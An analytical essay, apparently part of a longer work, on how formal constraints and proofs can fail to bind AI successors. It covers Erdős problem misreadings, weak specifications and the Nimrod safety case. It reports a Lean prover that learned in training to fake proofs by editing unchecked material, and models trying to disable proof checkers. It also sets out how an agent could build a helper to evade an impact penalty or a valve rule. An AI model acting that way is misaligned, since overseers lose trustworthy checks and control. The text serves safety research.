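The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand questions, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Number 124 starts from a list of bases, which are different whole numbers of 3 or more. Each base supplies its powers, and a sum may use each power once. The bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, supply 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, then 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, then 1, 7, 49 and so on. Erdős asked whether such sums reach every large enough whole number whenever the bases d₁, …, dᵣ satisfy:

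1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The bases 3, 4 and 7 only just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

Erdős posed the problem in three papers. The first, a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, has two further conditions. Sums may use only powers with at least some chosen exponent, which must be 1 or more, so they can't use 1, the zeroth power of every base. The bases must also have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of it. Two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997 contain neither condition. Without the limit on exponents, a short argument settles the problem.

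Write out all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, starting with the 1s, and take them one at a time. Suppose that the powers taken so far add up to S, and that sums of them reach every whole number up to S. If the next power, x, is at most S + 1, then adding x to those sums reaches every number up to S + x. So it is enough to show that x ≤ S + 1 at every step. For any base d, let dᵉ be its smallest power not yet taken, which is at least x. The powers of d already taken add up to:

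1 + d + … + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1)

Adding this up over all the bases and using Erdős's condition gives S ≥ x − 1, or x ≤ S + 1, so the sums reach every whole number. The argument depends on the 1s, because if the smallest available power is 3, no sum equals 1 or 2 and the first step fails.

In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, proved the easier version on its own within hours. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users on 30 November whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom then replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the easier question in at least one source, but that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder question from 1996. Bloom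 thought the easier question was about as hard as a contest problem and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously before.

Lean could not have detected the mismatch, because the proof was valid for the statement that Lean checked. The mismatch was found because Buzzard asked about the statement and Bloom knew the 1996 paper. Erdős died in 1996, and it's still uncertain what he intended. Bloom speculated that Erdős meant to pose the harder question in the statement published in 1997 but miswrote it. However, the easy argument doesn't appear in the 1996 paper, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

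### Correct answers to the wrong question

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give counts for a whole collection of problems. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on the Gemini model, on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians set aside 12 as ambiguous and graded the rest:

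| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, then, about four in five missed the intended question.

Aletheia wrote in ordinary mathematical prose, and most of these misses came from ambiguous terms. Bloom's website defines its terms, but Aletheia did not have those definitions and often used a different accepted meaning. Other problem statements were missing a condition, omitted either on the website or by Erdős himself. The website copied problem 75 accurately, but Erdős's formulation was flawed. Feng and colleagues learned this from outside experts after Aletheia had solved the problem as written.

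Exact formal statements would have removed the ambiguity, but whoever wrote them would have had to choose a meaning for each term. Feng and colleagues note that an expert still has to judge whether a formal proof addresses the intended question.

The 50 misread problems make up 7% of the 700 but 79% of the correct answers. (Nobody counted misreadings among the failed answers, so the 7% is a minimum.) This is probably because many old open problems are hard as intended, while a misread version is often trivial. Trying all 700 and keeping whatever has a correct proof therefore favors misreadings, even if the system isn't trying to exploit them. Similarly, a parent that drafted twenty versions of a constraint and kept the first one it could prove about its successor would tend to keep a weak one.

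### Programs that pass a weak check

The same thing happens when a model writes a program to fit a formal specification and proves that it fits. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, assembled 12,504 such specifications in three verification languages and tried nine models on most of them. In the main results, 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean were solved by at least one model. A task counted as solved if the verifier accepted the program and a script found no known form of cheating.

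Bursuc and colleagues then read five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and problem source, at most about 125 programs in total. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from one language into another. In Dafny, models gave trivial solutions where the specification was weak. Bursuc and colleagues do not count this as cheating, since the programs meet the specifications they were given, even though those specifications don't capture the intended task. The sample is small, and weak specifications are probably more common among the successes than in the whole benchmark because they are easier to satisfy.

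In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write the specification itself. They gave models 581 programming contest problems and asked for formal conditions that would accept every right answer and reject every wrong one.

One of the problems is small enough to check by hand. It asks for a way to split the whole numbers from l to r into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1. The list always has an even number of entries. OpenAI's model GPT-5.3-Codex required the numbers to lie in the right range and no number to appear twice. For each pair (a, b), in place of "a and b have no common factor above 1", it wrote the equivalent of:

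a is odd, or b is odd

This rules out a common factor of 2 but no other. For the numbers from 3 to 6, there are three possible pairings:

| Pairing | Correct? | Does the check accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (5, 6) | Yes | Yes |
| (3, 5) and (4, 6) | No, since 4 and 6 share the factor 2 | No |
| (3, 6) and (4, 5) | No, since 3 and 6 share the factor 3 | Yes |

The third pairing came from faulty programs that people had entered in the contest, so no AI system exploited this check. But a faulty program could pass it on every input by pairing the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. Each pair then adds up to l + r, which is odd because the list has an even length. One number in each pair is therefore odd, and the check accepts them all. So the program could have a valid proof covering every possible input and still pair 3 with 6.

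Models make such mistakes even on problems they can solve. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-Codex's ordinary code on 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification, and it solved 153 of them in Python. In a problem about choosing the best rectangle that a set of sticks can form, its specification defined the comparison that decides which rectangle is better but never used it in the final condition. A parent that understands very well what it wants can make the same kind of mistake when it writes the formula.

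These slips don't show up when a specification is tested only on cases it should accept. When Agarwal and colleagues checked only whether a specification accepted valid inputs and right answers, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 77% of the problems, but this fell to 58% when the specification also had to reject bad inputs and wrong answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 82% to 78%. Most of the bad cases came from contestants trying to break one another's programs. The pumping station's operators would also have found nothing wrong with their rule if they had tried it only on ordinary days.

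### Specifications fitted to faulty code

A model that can see the program while it writes the specification may copy the program's mistakes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 903 faulty programs written by human contestants. They gave each of three models the written requirement and the faulty program, without mentioning the fault, and asked for a formal specification. If the specification is faithful to the requirement, verification should fail, because the program does not meet that requirement.

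The models wrote 1,730 specifications with valid syntax, and the verifier accepted the faulty program under 185 of them. Of those, 74 were too weak to expose the fault, and 111 described what the faulty code did instead of what was required. Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications automatically by running test cases, and this sorting agreed only moderately with human judgement. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the models' results worse.

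The strongest model, GPT-5.5, was the least likely to write a specification that let a faulty program through. It did so in 33 of its 727 valid specifications, compared with 83 of 490 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Its share of faithful specifications was only slightly higher, at 26% against 25%. But many of its specifications were too complex for the automatic method to classify, and some of those may have been faithful.

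Requiring proofs to succeed can make a specification follow the code more closely. In a separate test on correct programs, Wang and colleagues found that the verifier accepted 23% of the specifications when the models were given only the code, and 18% when they were also given the requirement. In one example, the requirement defined a quantity step by step, and GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that did the same. The verifier could not prove that the program's one-line formula matched this definition. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately.

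A parent should therefore be careful about who writes the constraint and when. Suppose the company that built the station's new planner also supplies the specification, and the operators accept it because the proof succeeds. If the planner already opens W when the main is at high pressure, a specification based on its code will permit that, and the proof will still be sound.

### Changing the statement

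In these cases the specification stayed fixed during the proof, and any proof that the verifier accepted was about that specification. Some systems have instead tampered with the task, by altering the statement or adding assumptions that nobody had granted them. A comparison with a trusted copy of the statement, like the one that Lean's comparator tool makes, can catch this. It would not help with the check that accepts (3, 6), because there the trusted copy is wrong. (The faults in Lean's own software are a separate problem.)

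Training that rewards accepted proofs can teach a system to tamper. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, describe a Lean prover from the Chinese company Meituan whose success rate in training shot up at around the 80th step. The original checks confirmed that each proof compiled and that the target theorem kept its wording, but the model could still edit the material around the theorem. It had learned to produce fake proofs that way. The developers added a stricter check of the surrounding material and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

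| Version of the model | Passed the original checks | Also passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the original checks | 97.6% | 27.9% |
| Trained with the stricter check | 68.6% | 48.7% |

The version that looked nearly perfect had proved far fewer theorems than the second version. Even the second version produced many proofs that only the stricter check rejected.

Of this evidence, the Meituan case is the closest to the successor's situation in one respect, because training rewarded the model for anything that passed the checks. It supports the claim that strong optimisation finds gaps that competent developers have missed. But the gap was in the test of whether a proof was genuine, and the developers could close much of it by checking more of the file. A constraint whose wording misses its purpose can be harder to repair, because the people who wrote it must first work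 out what else they meant.

Bursuc and colleagues also had to block attempts to switch off the proof checker or to replace a specification with one that is trivially true. They had prepared for another form of tampering, hiding part of the task from the verifier, but no model tried it.

### Systems that find the fault

AI provers can also detect that a statement is broken. In *Ax-Prover*, Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that gives a general-purpose language model tools for working in Lean. They tested it on contest problems, most of which a model had translated into Lean. One translated problem required a proof that four different primes add up to 190, where each prime had to be one of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The only primes on that list are 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 17.

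The original problem was probably to arrange those eight digits into four two-digit primes, which do add up to 190. In the translation, the digits themselves seem to have become the primes. Ax-Prover began its proof sketch by noting that the sum must be 17. When Breen and colleagues replaced the statement with its negation, Ax-Prover proved it.

A parent would want this behaviour from any system that helps to write or check constraints. But the statement in this case was false, and a false statement is easier to notice than a weak one because the prover gets stuck. A weak statement is easier to prove, so the attempt may show no sign of a problem. Aristotle proved the easier version of problem 124 without difficulty. Breen and colleagues do not report how many broken statements Ax-Prover noticed or how many it missed.

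Formal work can also expose gaps in human reasoning. Breen and colleagues used Ax-Prover to check a published theorem about matrices used in encryption. The original proof took the smallest member of certain sets without checking that the sets had any members, and in the simplest case one of them is empty. The theorem was still true, and the formal proof fixed the gap.

In mathematics, an answer that satisfies only the literal wording of a problem can still be useful, because it shows people where the wording needs repair. Feng and colleagues planned to propose revised wording for the 50 problems that Aletheia had answered in an unintended sense. Those answers mostly took up experts' time. The operators of the pumping station could learn about W with as little harm if the successor proposed opening it during a trial. If they first learn about W from the successor's actions on a high-pressure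 evening, the pipes may already have burst.

### What a direct test would need

Direct evidence would come from testing an agent that has its own goal and a side constraint with a valid certificate. The forbidden action would have to serve the goal well, so that the agent would gain from finding a substitute. Before the trial, the people who wrote the constraint would list the outcomes they wanted to prevent. Experimenters would then count how often the agent satisfied the formula but still caused one of those outcomes.

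The mathematical results and the programming studies do not meet these conditions, because in all of them the formal statement was the target. Their percentages therefore do not estimate how often a successor would open W.

The shielded learners of Alshiekh and colleagues would be a natural starting point because they already combine a goal with a proven rule. Experimenters could simulate the pumping station, with its verified gate and the three ways around it, and run planners of increasing strength on high-pressure evenings. Running each planner without the gate as well would show how much of its use of W came from losing V. Another run, in which opening W saved no money, would distinguish planners that use W for gain from those that open it by chance.

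If the argument about capable successors is right, no planner will violate the formula, and the stronger planners will send high-pressure water into the town's pipes more often than the weaker ones. If the stronger planners find W but still wait for the pressure to fall, or find cheaper ways to fill the tanks that also protect the pipes, that would be evidence against the argument.

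## Constraints that name the agent

The simplest way around the pumping station's rule is to have something else open V. The rule covers only this agent's commands, so the successor can use the fire service's controller or build its own. For example, it could put twenty lines of code on a spare computer already connected to V to hold the valve open whenever the tanks are low. The log of the successor's own commands would show no violations, and the certificate would still be valid.

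An engineer might object that the helper's commands are the successor's, because the successor wrote them in advance. The operators can adopt that reading, but then the proof's assumption that every command from the agent to V passes through the gate is false, because the helper's commands go around it. The pipes get 8 bar on either reading of "the agent", because of the constraint's wording if the term is read narrowly and because of an error in the world model if it is read broadly.

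Having a subordinate can change which tasks an agent will start. In an experiment in *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-Max refused 57% of hazardous tasks when working alone and 18% when it had a subordinate and was under pressure to finish. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, became more likely to refuse.

### Writing about the valve instead

The operators could drop the agent from the rule and write about the valve:

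- Agent-relative wording: G( s > 5 → the agent sends V no open command )
- Outcome wording: G( s > 5 → V is shut )

An agent-relative wording limits what one agent does. An outcome wording limits what happens, whoever brings it about. With S reading 8, they treat the same events differently:

| Event | Agent-relative wording | Outcome wording |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens V | Broken | Broken |
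| A helper that the agent built opens V | Satisfied | Broken |
| A fire crew opens V by hand | Satisfied | Broken |
| The agent locks the fire crew out, and V stays shut | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The outcome wording deals with the helper, but the gate can't enforce it because the fire crew's actions don't pass through the gate. The algorithm that Alshiekh and colleagues used for the water tank would have to treat the crew as part of the environment. In any state where the crew can reach V, they might open it at 8 bar, so if the agent has no way to stop them, the algorithm finds no safe state and can't produce a shield. If the agent can cut the fire service's line to V and lock the valve house before anyone gets there, the algorithm keeps only that plan, and the rule the operators wanted for safe pipes would oblige the agent to obstruct firefighters.

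They could soften the rule to forbid only actions after which the probability that V is open at high pressure exceeds, say, one in a million. But suppose the fire crew opens V on one such evening in a hundred unless the agent interferes. Then every action except interference, even doing nothing, breaks the rule.

The rule could instead count only the risk that the agent's action adds. It would then need a baseline, a description of what would have happened otherwise, and a limit on how far ahead to look. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that lifting a finger can alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds, and so change who is born. Over a long enough period, nearly every action makes some openings of V more likely and others less likely. They conclude that a usable measure must count only predictable effects, which makes the rule depend on how well somebody can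 predict.

### Nozick's side constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the same choice for moral rules in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person who cares about rights might aim to minimise the total number of violations, a goal Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". This goal can require the person to violate someone's rights. If punishing an innocent person would stop a mob from burning part of a town over a crime, the punishment serves the goal, because the mob would violate far more rights.

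Alternatively, the person can treat rights as side constraints on their own actions, as the successor treats the rule about V. They then may not punish the innocent, even when refusing means that more people will suffer worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* states that A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z.

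The mob case has a parallel at the station. An agent whose goal is to minimise the time V is open at high pressure would open V for a minute tonight if that kept the fire service from opening it for an hour tomorrow. The agent-relative rule forbids this and imposes no duty to prevent tomorrow's opening, because it applies only to what "this agent" does. In a footnote, Nozick considers turning a side constraint into a goal by giving one's own violations infinite negative weight. The goal would then have to contain an indexical, a phrase such as "my doing something" whose meaning depends on who uses it. Nozick calls such conversions "gimmicky". Without any reference to the agent, the rule becomes an outcome for the agent to secure, by managing other people if necessary.

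Critics find side constraints paradoxical because, if a rule matters so much, breaking it once to prevent three breaches seems worthwhile. Nozick replies that people lead separate lives, and nobody may use one of them as a means to benefit the rest. His reply doesn't justify an agent-relative constraint on bursting pipes, because pipes have no rights and the operators want them intact no matter whose command would burst them. The operators have a different reason to use the agent-relative form: a constraint that covered bursts by anyone would put the agent in charge of the fire crew.

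Among people, law and custom limit the use of hired killers to get around a ban on killing, because someone who pays for a killing is guilty too. Nozick mentions hiring only in passing, when he asks whether it would be more permissible to pay someone else to kill an animal. A formula doesn't cover accomplices unless its designers add a rule about them.

### A penalty on the agent's power

Some researchers have tried to limit what an agent can do to the world without listing forbidden acts or outcomes. Their proposals, called impact measures, subtract a penalty from the agent's score when it changes the world too much. Alex Turner explained one of them, attainable utility preservation, on the podcast AXRP (2021). The agent gets an ordinary goal, such as crossing a room, and loses points for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. An agent that seizes the building's control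 system becomes able to do many new things, so it gets a large penalty even if nobody thought to forbid the seizure.

Write Qᵢ(a) for the score the agent could reach on other goal i if it took action a now and then did its best at goal i. Write ∅ for doing nothing for one turn. A simple form of the penalty is:

penalty(a) = the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|

The penalty is agent-relative because every Qᵢ describes what this agent could achieve. Stuart Armstrong found that this leaves a loophole and explained it in a series of posts, *Subagents and impact measures*. The simplest example is in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020).

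A robot stands in a long corridor and wants to press a blue button at the far end. Along the wall are alcoves, and a robot that steps into one gains the permanent ability to teleport anywhere, which stands for becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designers measure how well the robot could do at one other goal, reaching a red button that only a teleporting robot can get to. Reaching it is worth 1, and each turn of delay multiplies the value by a discount factor, here 0.9. If the nearest alcove is k moves away, the robot needs k turns to get there and one more to teleport, so Q is 0.9^(k+1). The robot starts two moves from an alcove:

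| Robot's action | Moves to the nearest alcove afterwards | Q | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps closer to an alcove | 1 | 0.810 | 0.081 |
| Does nothing | 2 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Steps away | 3 | 0.656 | 0.073 |
| Works on a helper beside it | 2 | 0.729 | 0 |

If the penalty has enough weight, a robot on its own zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from an alcove, and never becomes powerful, as the designers wanted.

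But the robot can also build a helper from materials within reach. While it builds the helper, the robot can still reach the red button fastest by walking to the alcove itself, so Q stays at 0.729. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing forever, so its action is always ∅ and Qᵢ(∅) − Qᵢ(∅) is zero regardless of what else happens. The helper walks to the alcove, teleports to the blue button and collects the reward. The plan is worthwhile whenever walking down the corridor would take more than about three turns longer than building the helper.

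*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's longer post from 2020, gives a general recipe for the helper's program. The penalty depends on how well the agent would do if it switched to one of the other goals. So the helper watches for such a switch and, if it happens, helps or hinders the agent just enough to keep its score unchanged. Since the agent never switches, the helper never has to do this and can act freely.

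At the station, the measured goal might be to draw as much water from the main as possible. The successor can draw 100 litres a second now. It could draw 300 if it took control of W, but it would incur a penalty for the extra 200. Instead it builds a helper that controls W and is programmed to shut W if the successor tries to draw all it can. 300 litres a second flow into the town, but the successor's measured ability remains 100, so it avoids the penalty.

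The trick requires the agent to give up some control, because the helper must be one that it can't fully command. If the robot could order its helper to the red button, the quickest route would be to give the order, and Q would rise as the helper gained power. A parent is hardly better off, since it now has a powerful machine that neither it nor its successor directs.

Armstrong uses small imagined worlds to show that an agent can escape the constraint if it can design a suitable helper. The argument doesn't establish how easily a trained system would find such an escape.

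### Attempts to repair the penalty

An obvious repair is to add the helper's power to the agent's. That requires defining a helper, which Armstrong doubts anyone can do. Suppose the agent sets a boulder rolling past the red button. Nobody would measure the boulder's power by what it could achieve if it changed course, because it can't. But a machine with fixed programming can't change course either, since its program determines its path as surely as momentum determines the boulder's.

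Comparing the present with a world in which the agent had never acted helps somewhat. Doing nothing no longer resets the penalty to zero, so the agent still has to account for what its helper changes. Armstrong finds that the helper then faces a weaker rule than the designers intended. They wanted to keep the agent from gaining the ability to press the red button, but the helper only has to avoid pressing it.

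A reader of the longer post considered removing the comparison with doing nothing, but concluded that the agent would then have a reason to stop any human nearby from becoming too good at the measured goals. Another reader disagreed, at least for agents that can't observe everything. If the first reader is right, removing the comparison brings back the problem of the locked-out fire crew.

Turner proposed measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own goal instead of all the others. Turner reasoned that agents seek power to serve their goals, so a helper that kept this measure low would also hold back the goal. Armstrong responded with the example of a helper that takes, say, ten turns to build. If the agent finishes it on time, the helper restrains the agent for one turn and then pursues the goal. If the agent finishes it a turn late, the helper starts pursuing the goal at once. At every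 stage, continuing to build and pausing for a turn lead to the same expected score, so building adds no penalty. Turner largely agreed that an agent can game the measure by restricting its own future actions, but expected a better design to solve the problem.

The underlying point holds even without a helper. In Armstrong's world, a robot that disables its own ability to turn can walk straight past the red button without becoming more able to press it.

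Measures that restrict outcomes are harder for an agent to evade by building a helper. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) suggests describing the world by a huge number of well-chosen variables and requiring that the AI's actions have little effect on them. Naiff and Goel give the air pressure in Dhaka as one example. A helper's effect on the pressure counts as much as the agent's, so the agent gains nothing by building one. But these measures have the usual problems of outcome wording. Naiff and Goel observe that if the baseline is the world as it was when the agent was switched on, the agent has an incentive to undo changes that other people make. The choice of variables matters too. If impact meant the amount of mass moved, a slight shift in the Earth's motion, carried forward a billion years, would count as a larger impact than killing everyone on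 Earth.

### Successors that approve only acceptable successors

A parent can keep the agent-relative wording and add a clause about what the agent builds. Under this recursive repair, a controller is acceptable only if it respects the constraint and approves only controllers that are acceptable in the same sense. The helper with the line to V violates the constraint, so a successor that builds it has approved an unacceptable controller and is itself unacceptable.

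The exact phrasing decides whether the repair works at all, as *Working through a small tiling result* shows for the program that must say yes to chocolate. Carried over to the station, a natural attempt is:

X is acceptable if X never sends V an open command while S reads above 5, and every controller that X approves is acceptable.

Suppose the parent approves Y whenever it finds a proof that Y is acceptable. To prove itself acceptable, the parent must show that for every Y, if there is a proof that Y is acceptable, then Y is acceptable. Suppose one such Y plainly opens V at 8 bar. "Y is acceptable" is then false, so the parent would be showing that its axioms never prove this falsehood. By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So a parent that could prove itself acceptable could also prove the falsehood, and its proofs would be worthless.

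Payor's repair inserts a few words:

X is acceptable if X never sends V an open command while S reads above 5, and if, for every controller Y that X approves, *there is a proof that* Y is acceptable.

What the parent now has to show about its own approvals is that for every Y, if there is a proof that Y is acceptable, then there is a proof that Y is acceptable. That is trivially true. The parent can prove itself acceptable, and so it can approve an exact copy of itself, or a far more capable controller that comes with a proof. (The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about proofs, which logicians know how to handle.)

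If the axioms prove only true statements, the guarantee holds for every generation. The parent obeys the rule, so any successor it approves has a proof of acceptability. That successor is therefore acceptable and obeys the rule too, so whatever it approves also has a proof. Nobody has to know in advance how many generations there will be or how they will think.

Payor calls the result brittle. The parent still rejects a controller that accepts a proof that a proof exists, although such a controller would do no harm if the axioms are sound. One reader suggested accepting a small risk at each step, provided the risks shrink fast enough. If the first handover has at most a 0.5% chance of failing, and that limit halves each time, the total risk over any number of generations stays below 1%. Payor asked why anyone should trust the probabilities.

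Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, which is roughly the property of accepting correction and shutdown. This doesn't defeat the recursive repair, because the parent can refuse any controller that comes without a proof, though this means refusing some harmless ones.

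The clause about approval also leaves gaps. The successor can ask the fire service's controller to open V without having built or approved that controller. Yudkowsky's happiness-seeking AI went from an external machine to paid humans to an advertising campaign, and a clause about building covers only the machine. It is also unclear whether "controller" includes a float that the successor connects to V to open it when the tanks run low, which is the same problem as Armstrong's boulder. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines "recursively corrigible" goals, which lead an agent to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. The definition assumes a known set of actions that create agents without such goals, and someone would have to list those actions for the station.

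### What later generations inherit

The recursive clause passes on the constraint exactly as written. Suppose the operators' rule mentions V but not W. The successor opens W at 8 bar and is still acceptable. It builds a third-generation controller that does the same, with a valid proof, and that controller builds a fourth. The induction guarantees that the tenth generation will obey the rule about V, but it doesn't prevent that generation from opening W, and no one compares the rule with its purpose at any step.

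The wording can also stop serving its purpose as the station changes. If the third generation replaces V with a better valve a few metres along the main, no controller will ever send V an open command again, and every later certificate will be trivially true. A human crew would apply the old rule to the new valve without being told.

Later generations can repair some errors. A fifth generation that understands the rule's purpose is allowed to build a sixth that stops high-pressure water from reaching the town through any valve, as long as the sixth provably still obeys the rule about V, but nothing requires the fifth to do so.

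Errors that make the rule too strict are worse, because no acceptable controller may fix them. The rule keeps V shut when S is faulty and reads 9, even if the true pressure is 3 bar and the town needs water. A controller with a working second sensor would know it was safe to open V, but opening it would make that controller unacceptable. So the fifth generation can't approve such a controller, even if all the operators ask. The operators would have to install it themselves, and the rule as written doesn't oblige the fifth generation to let them.

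Under Hudson's proposal, each generation would inherit a willingness to be corrected. The agent can refuse changes to its goal without penalty, so it has no reason to block them in other ways. Its reward is calculated as though it had refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Hudson proves that the resulting goal favours the same actions as before, apart from accepting the changes. Operators who discovered W could then amend the rule in whichever generation was running the station. However, the protection covers only changes sent through "designated channels", and each generation also inherits the definition of those channels. If that definition names a control room that the third generation has replaced, the operators' correction may arrive by a route that no later controller has to accept.

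## Whether certification makes the failure worse

Each new controller at the pumping station can have a valid certificate for the rule about V, whatever it would do with W. Critics of certification worry that the certificate will lead the operators to give the controller too much control without watching it closely enough.

This worry contains two claims. The first is that a certified successor does more damage when it fails. The second is that certifying successors raises expected harm, which is the chance of a failure that nobody stops multiplied by the damage it does.

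Certification can make the average failure worse while reducing expected harm. Suppose that out of 100 uncertified successors, 6 would break the rule by opening V, bursting one pipe each, and 4 would open W, bursting two pipes each because the bypass feeds the oldest streets. These 10 failures burst 14 pipes, an average of 1.4 each. A proof prevents the 6 plain breaches, but the other 4 successors still burst 8 pipes. The average rises to 2 pipes per failure, although no successor does more damage than before and the town loses 6 fewer pipes.

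For certification to raise expected harm, people usually have to change what they do because of the certificate.

### Fewer failures and more harm

The argument that they will do so has four premises:

- A certificate makes the parent trust the successor more.
- A parent with more trust gives the successor wider powers or checks it less.
- The failures that remain lie where nobody proved anything.
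- A successor that will fail carries the same certificate as a sound one, so the certificate can't help the parent tell them apart.

If all of this is true, the parent relaxes its checks just when they are the only protection against the failures that are left. Some invented numbers show how this could outweigh the benefit of the proof:

| | Successors that fail | Failures that checks catch | Failures that get through |
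|---|---|---|---|
| No proof, strict checks | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| Proof, relaxed checks | 4% | 50% | 2% |

The certified successors fail less than half as often, but twice as many failures get through. If c is the share of failures that the relaxed checks catch, the two policies break even when:

4% × (1 − c) = 1%, so c = 75%

Wider powers raise this figure. If the operators also let a certified successor run the next town's valves, a missed failure might do k times as much damage. The condition becomes:

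4% × (1 − c) × k = 1%, so c = 1 − 1/(4k)

The checks must catch 87.5% of failures when k is 2 and 90% when k is 2.5. At 2.5, the original strict checks would only break even. If k is higher, the operators would need stricter checks than they had without the proof.

Even with no wider powers, 75% may leave less room to relax than it seems. Plain breaches are easy to catch because they show up in the log. Suppose the strict checks caught all 6 plain breaches and 3 of the 4 other failures, or 90% overall, so that 1 failure in 100 got through. Once the proof has removed the plain breaches, the same checks catch 3 of the remaining 4, which is 75%, and 1 in 100 still gets through. The town is no safer, because the proof removed only failures that the checks would have caught anyway, and any relaxation makes matters worse. If the strict checks had been equally good at catching both kinds, keeping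 them would have cut missed failures to 0.4 in 100.

The calculation also treats the 4% as fixed, which may be wrong for an agent that plans ahead. On a high-pressure evening, opening W scores 99 and waiting scores 60. Suppose the operators lock the bypass whenever they catch the successor using it, which lowers its score by 50 points. If they catch it 90% of the time, opening W scores 99 − 45 = 54 on average, and a successor that knows this will wait. If they catch it half the time, opening W averages 99 − 25 = 74, and the successor will open it. Opening W has the higher average whenever the catch rate is below 78%. Weaker checks can therefore cause failures as well as miss them, which is not a risk with a compression library.

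Relaxing a check can still be reasonable. Operators who know that 4% of certified successors fail might let the catch rate fall to 75% to save on night shifts. False assurance arises when they think the certificate covers more than it does. If they believe that only 1 certified successor in 200 fails, and their checks catch half of the failures, they will expect 0.25% of certified successors to fail undetected, a quarter of the earlier rate. The actual figure will be 2%, twice the earlier rate.

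### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking or overflowing fuel had most probably reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

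The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work but left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was among them. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer, a Ministry of Defence team, the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The Ministry team later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that the people from the Ministry team and QinetiQ "were lulled into a false sense of security".

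Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that safety cases in general had become "positively dangerous".

The evidence for that stronger statement is mixed. Much of the confidence in the Nimrod came before its safety case. People already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the Review blames this assumption for turning the safety case into a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave also reports that very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, knew the safety case existed, so it can't have made most people there careless. Any false assurance from the document must have mainly affected the managers and advisers who approved it.

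It is also unclear whether the aircraft would have been safer without a safety case. The design flaws dated from between about 1969 and 1989, and the RAF had flown with them for years before BAE Systems wrote anything. The Review concludes that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. Wasting the best chance to find the danger was a serious failure, but it did not make a safe aircraft dangerous. However, people might have taken one warning less seriously because they thought the safety work was nearly complete. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which the Review says should have been a "wake up call", although Haddon-Cave doesn't connect the response to the safety work in the summary.

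Safety engineers still disagree about how much to conclude from Nimrod. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report that Leveson, a critic of safety cases, thinks they may do harm even apart from their cost. The three consider some such objections credible, including the risk of confirmation bias, in which people arguing that a system is safe notice mainly the evidence that it is. Wilkinson, reviewing a paper by Leveson, objects that it relies too heavily on Nimrod and that published data from the North Sea oil industry do not support its criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) takes Nimrod as evidence that good safety cases are crucial. Haddon-Cave also recommended keeping safety cases, renamed "Risk Cases", with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

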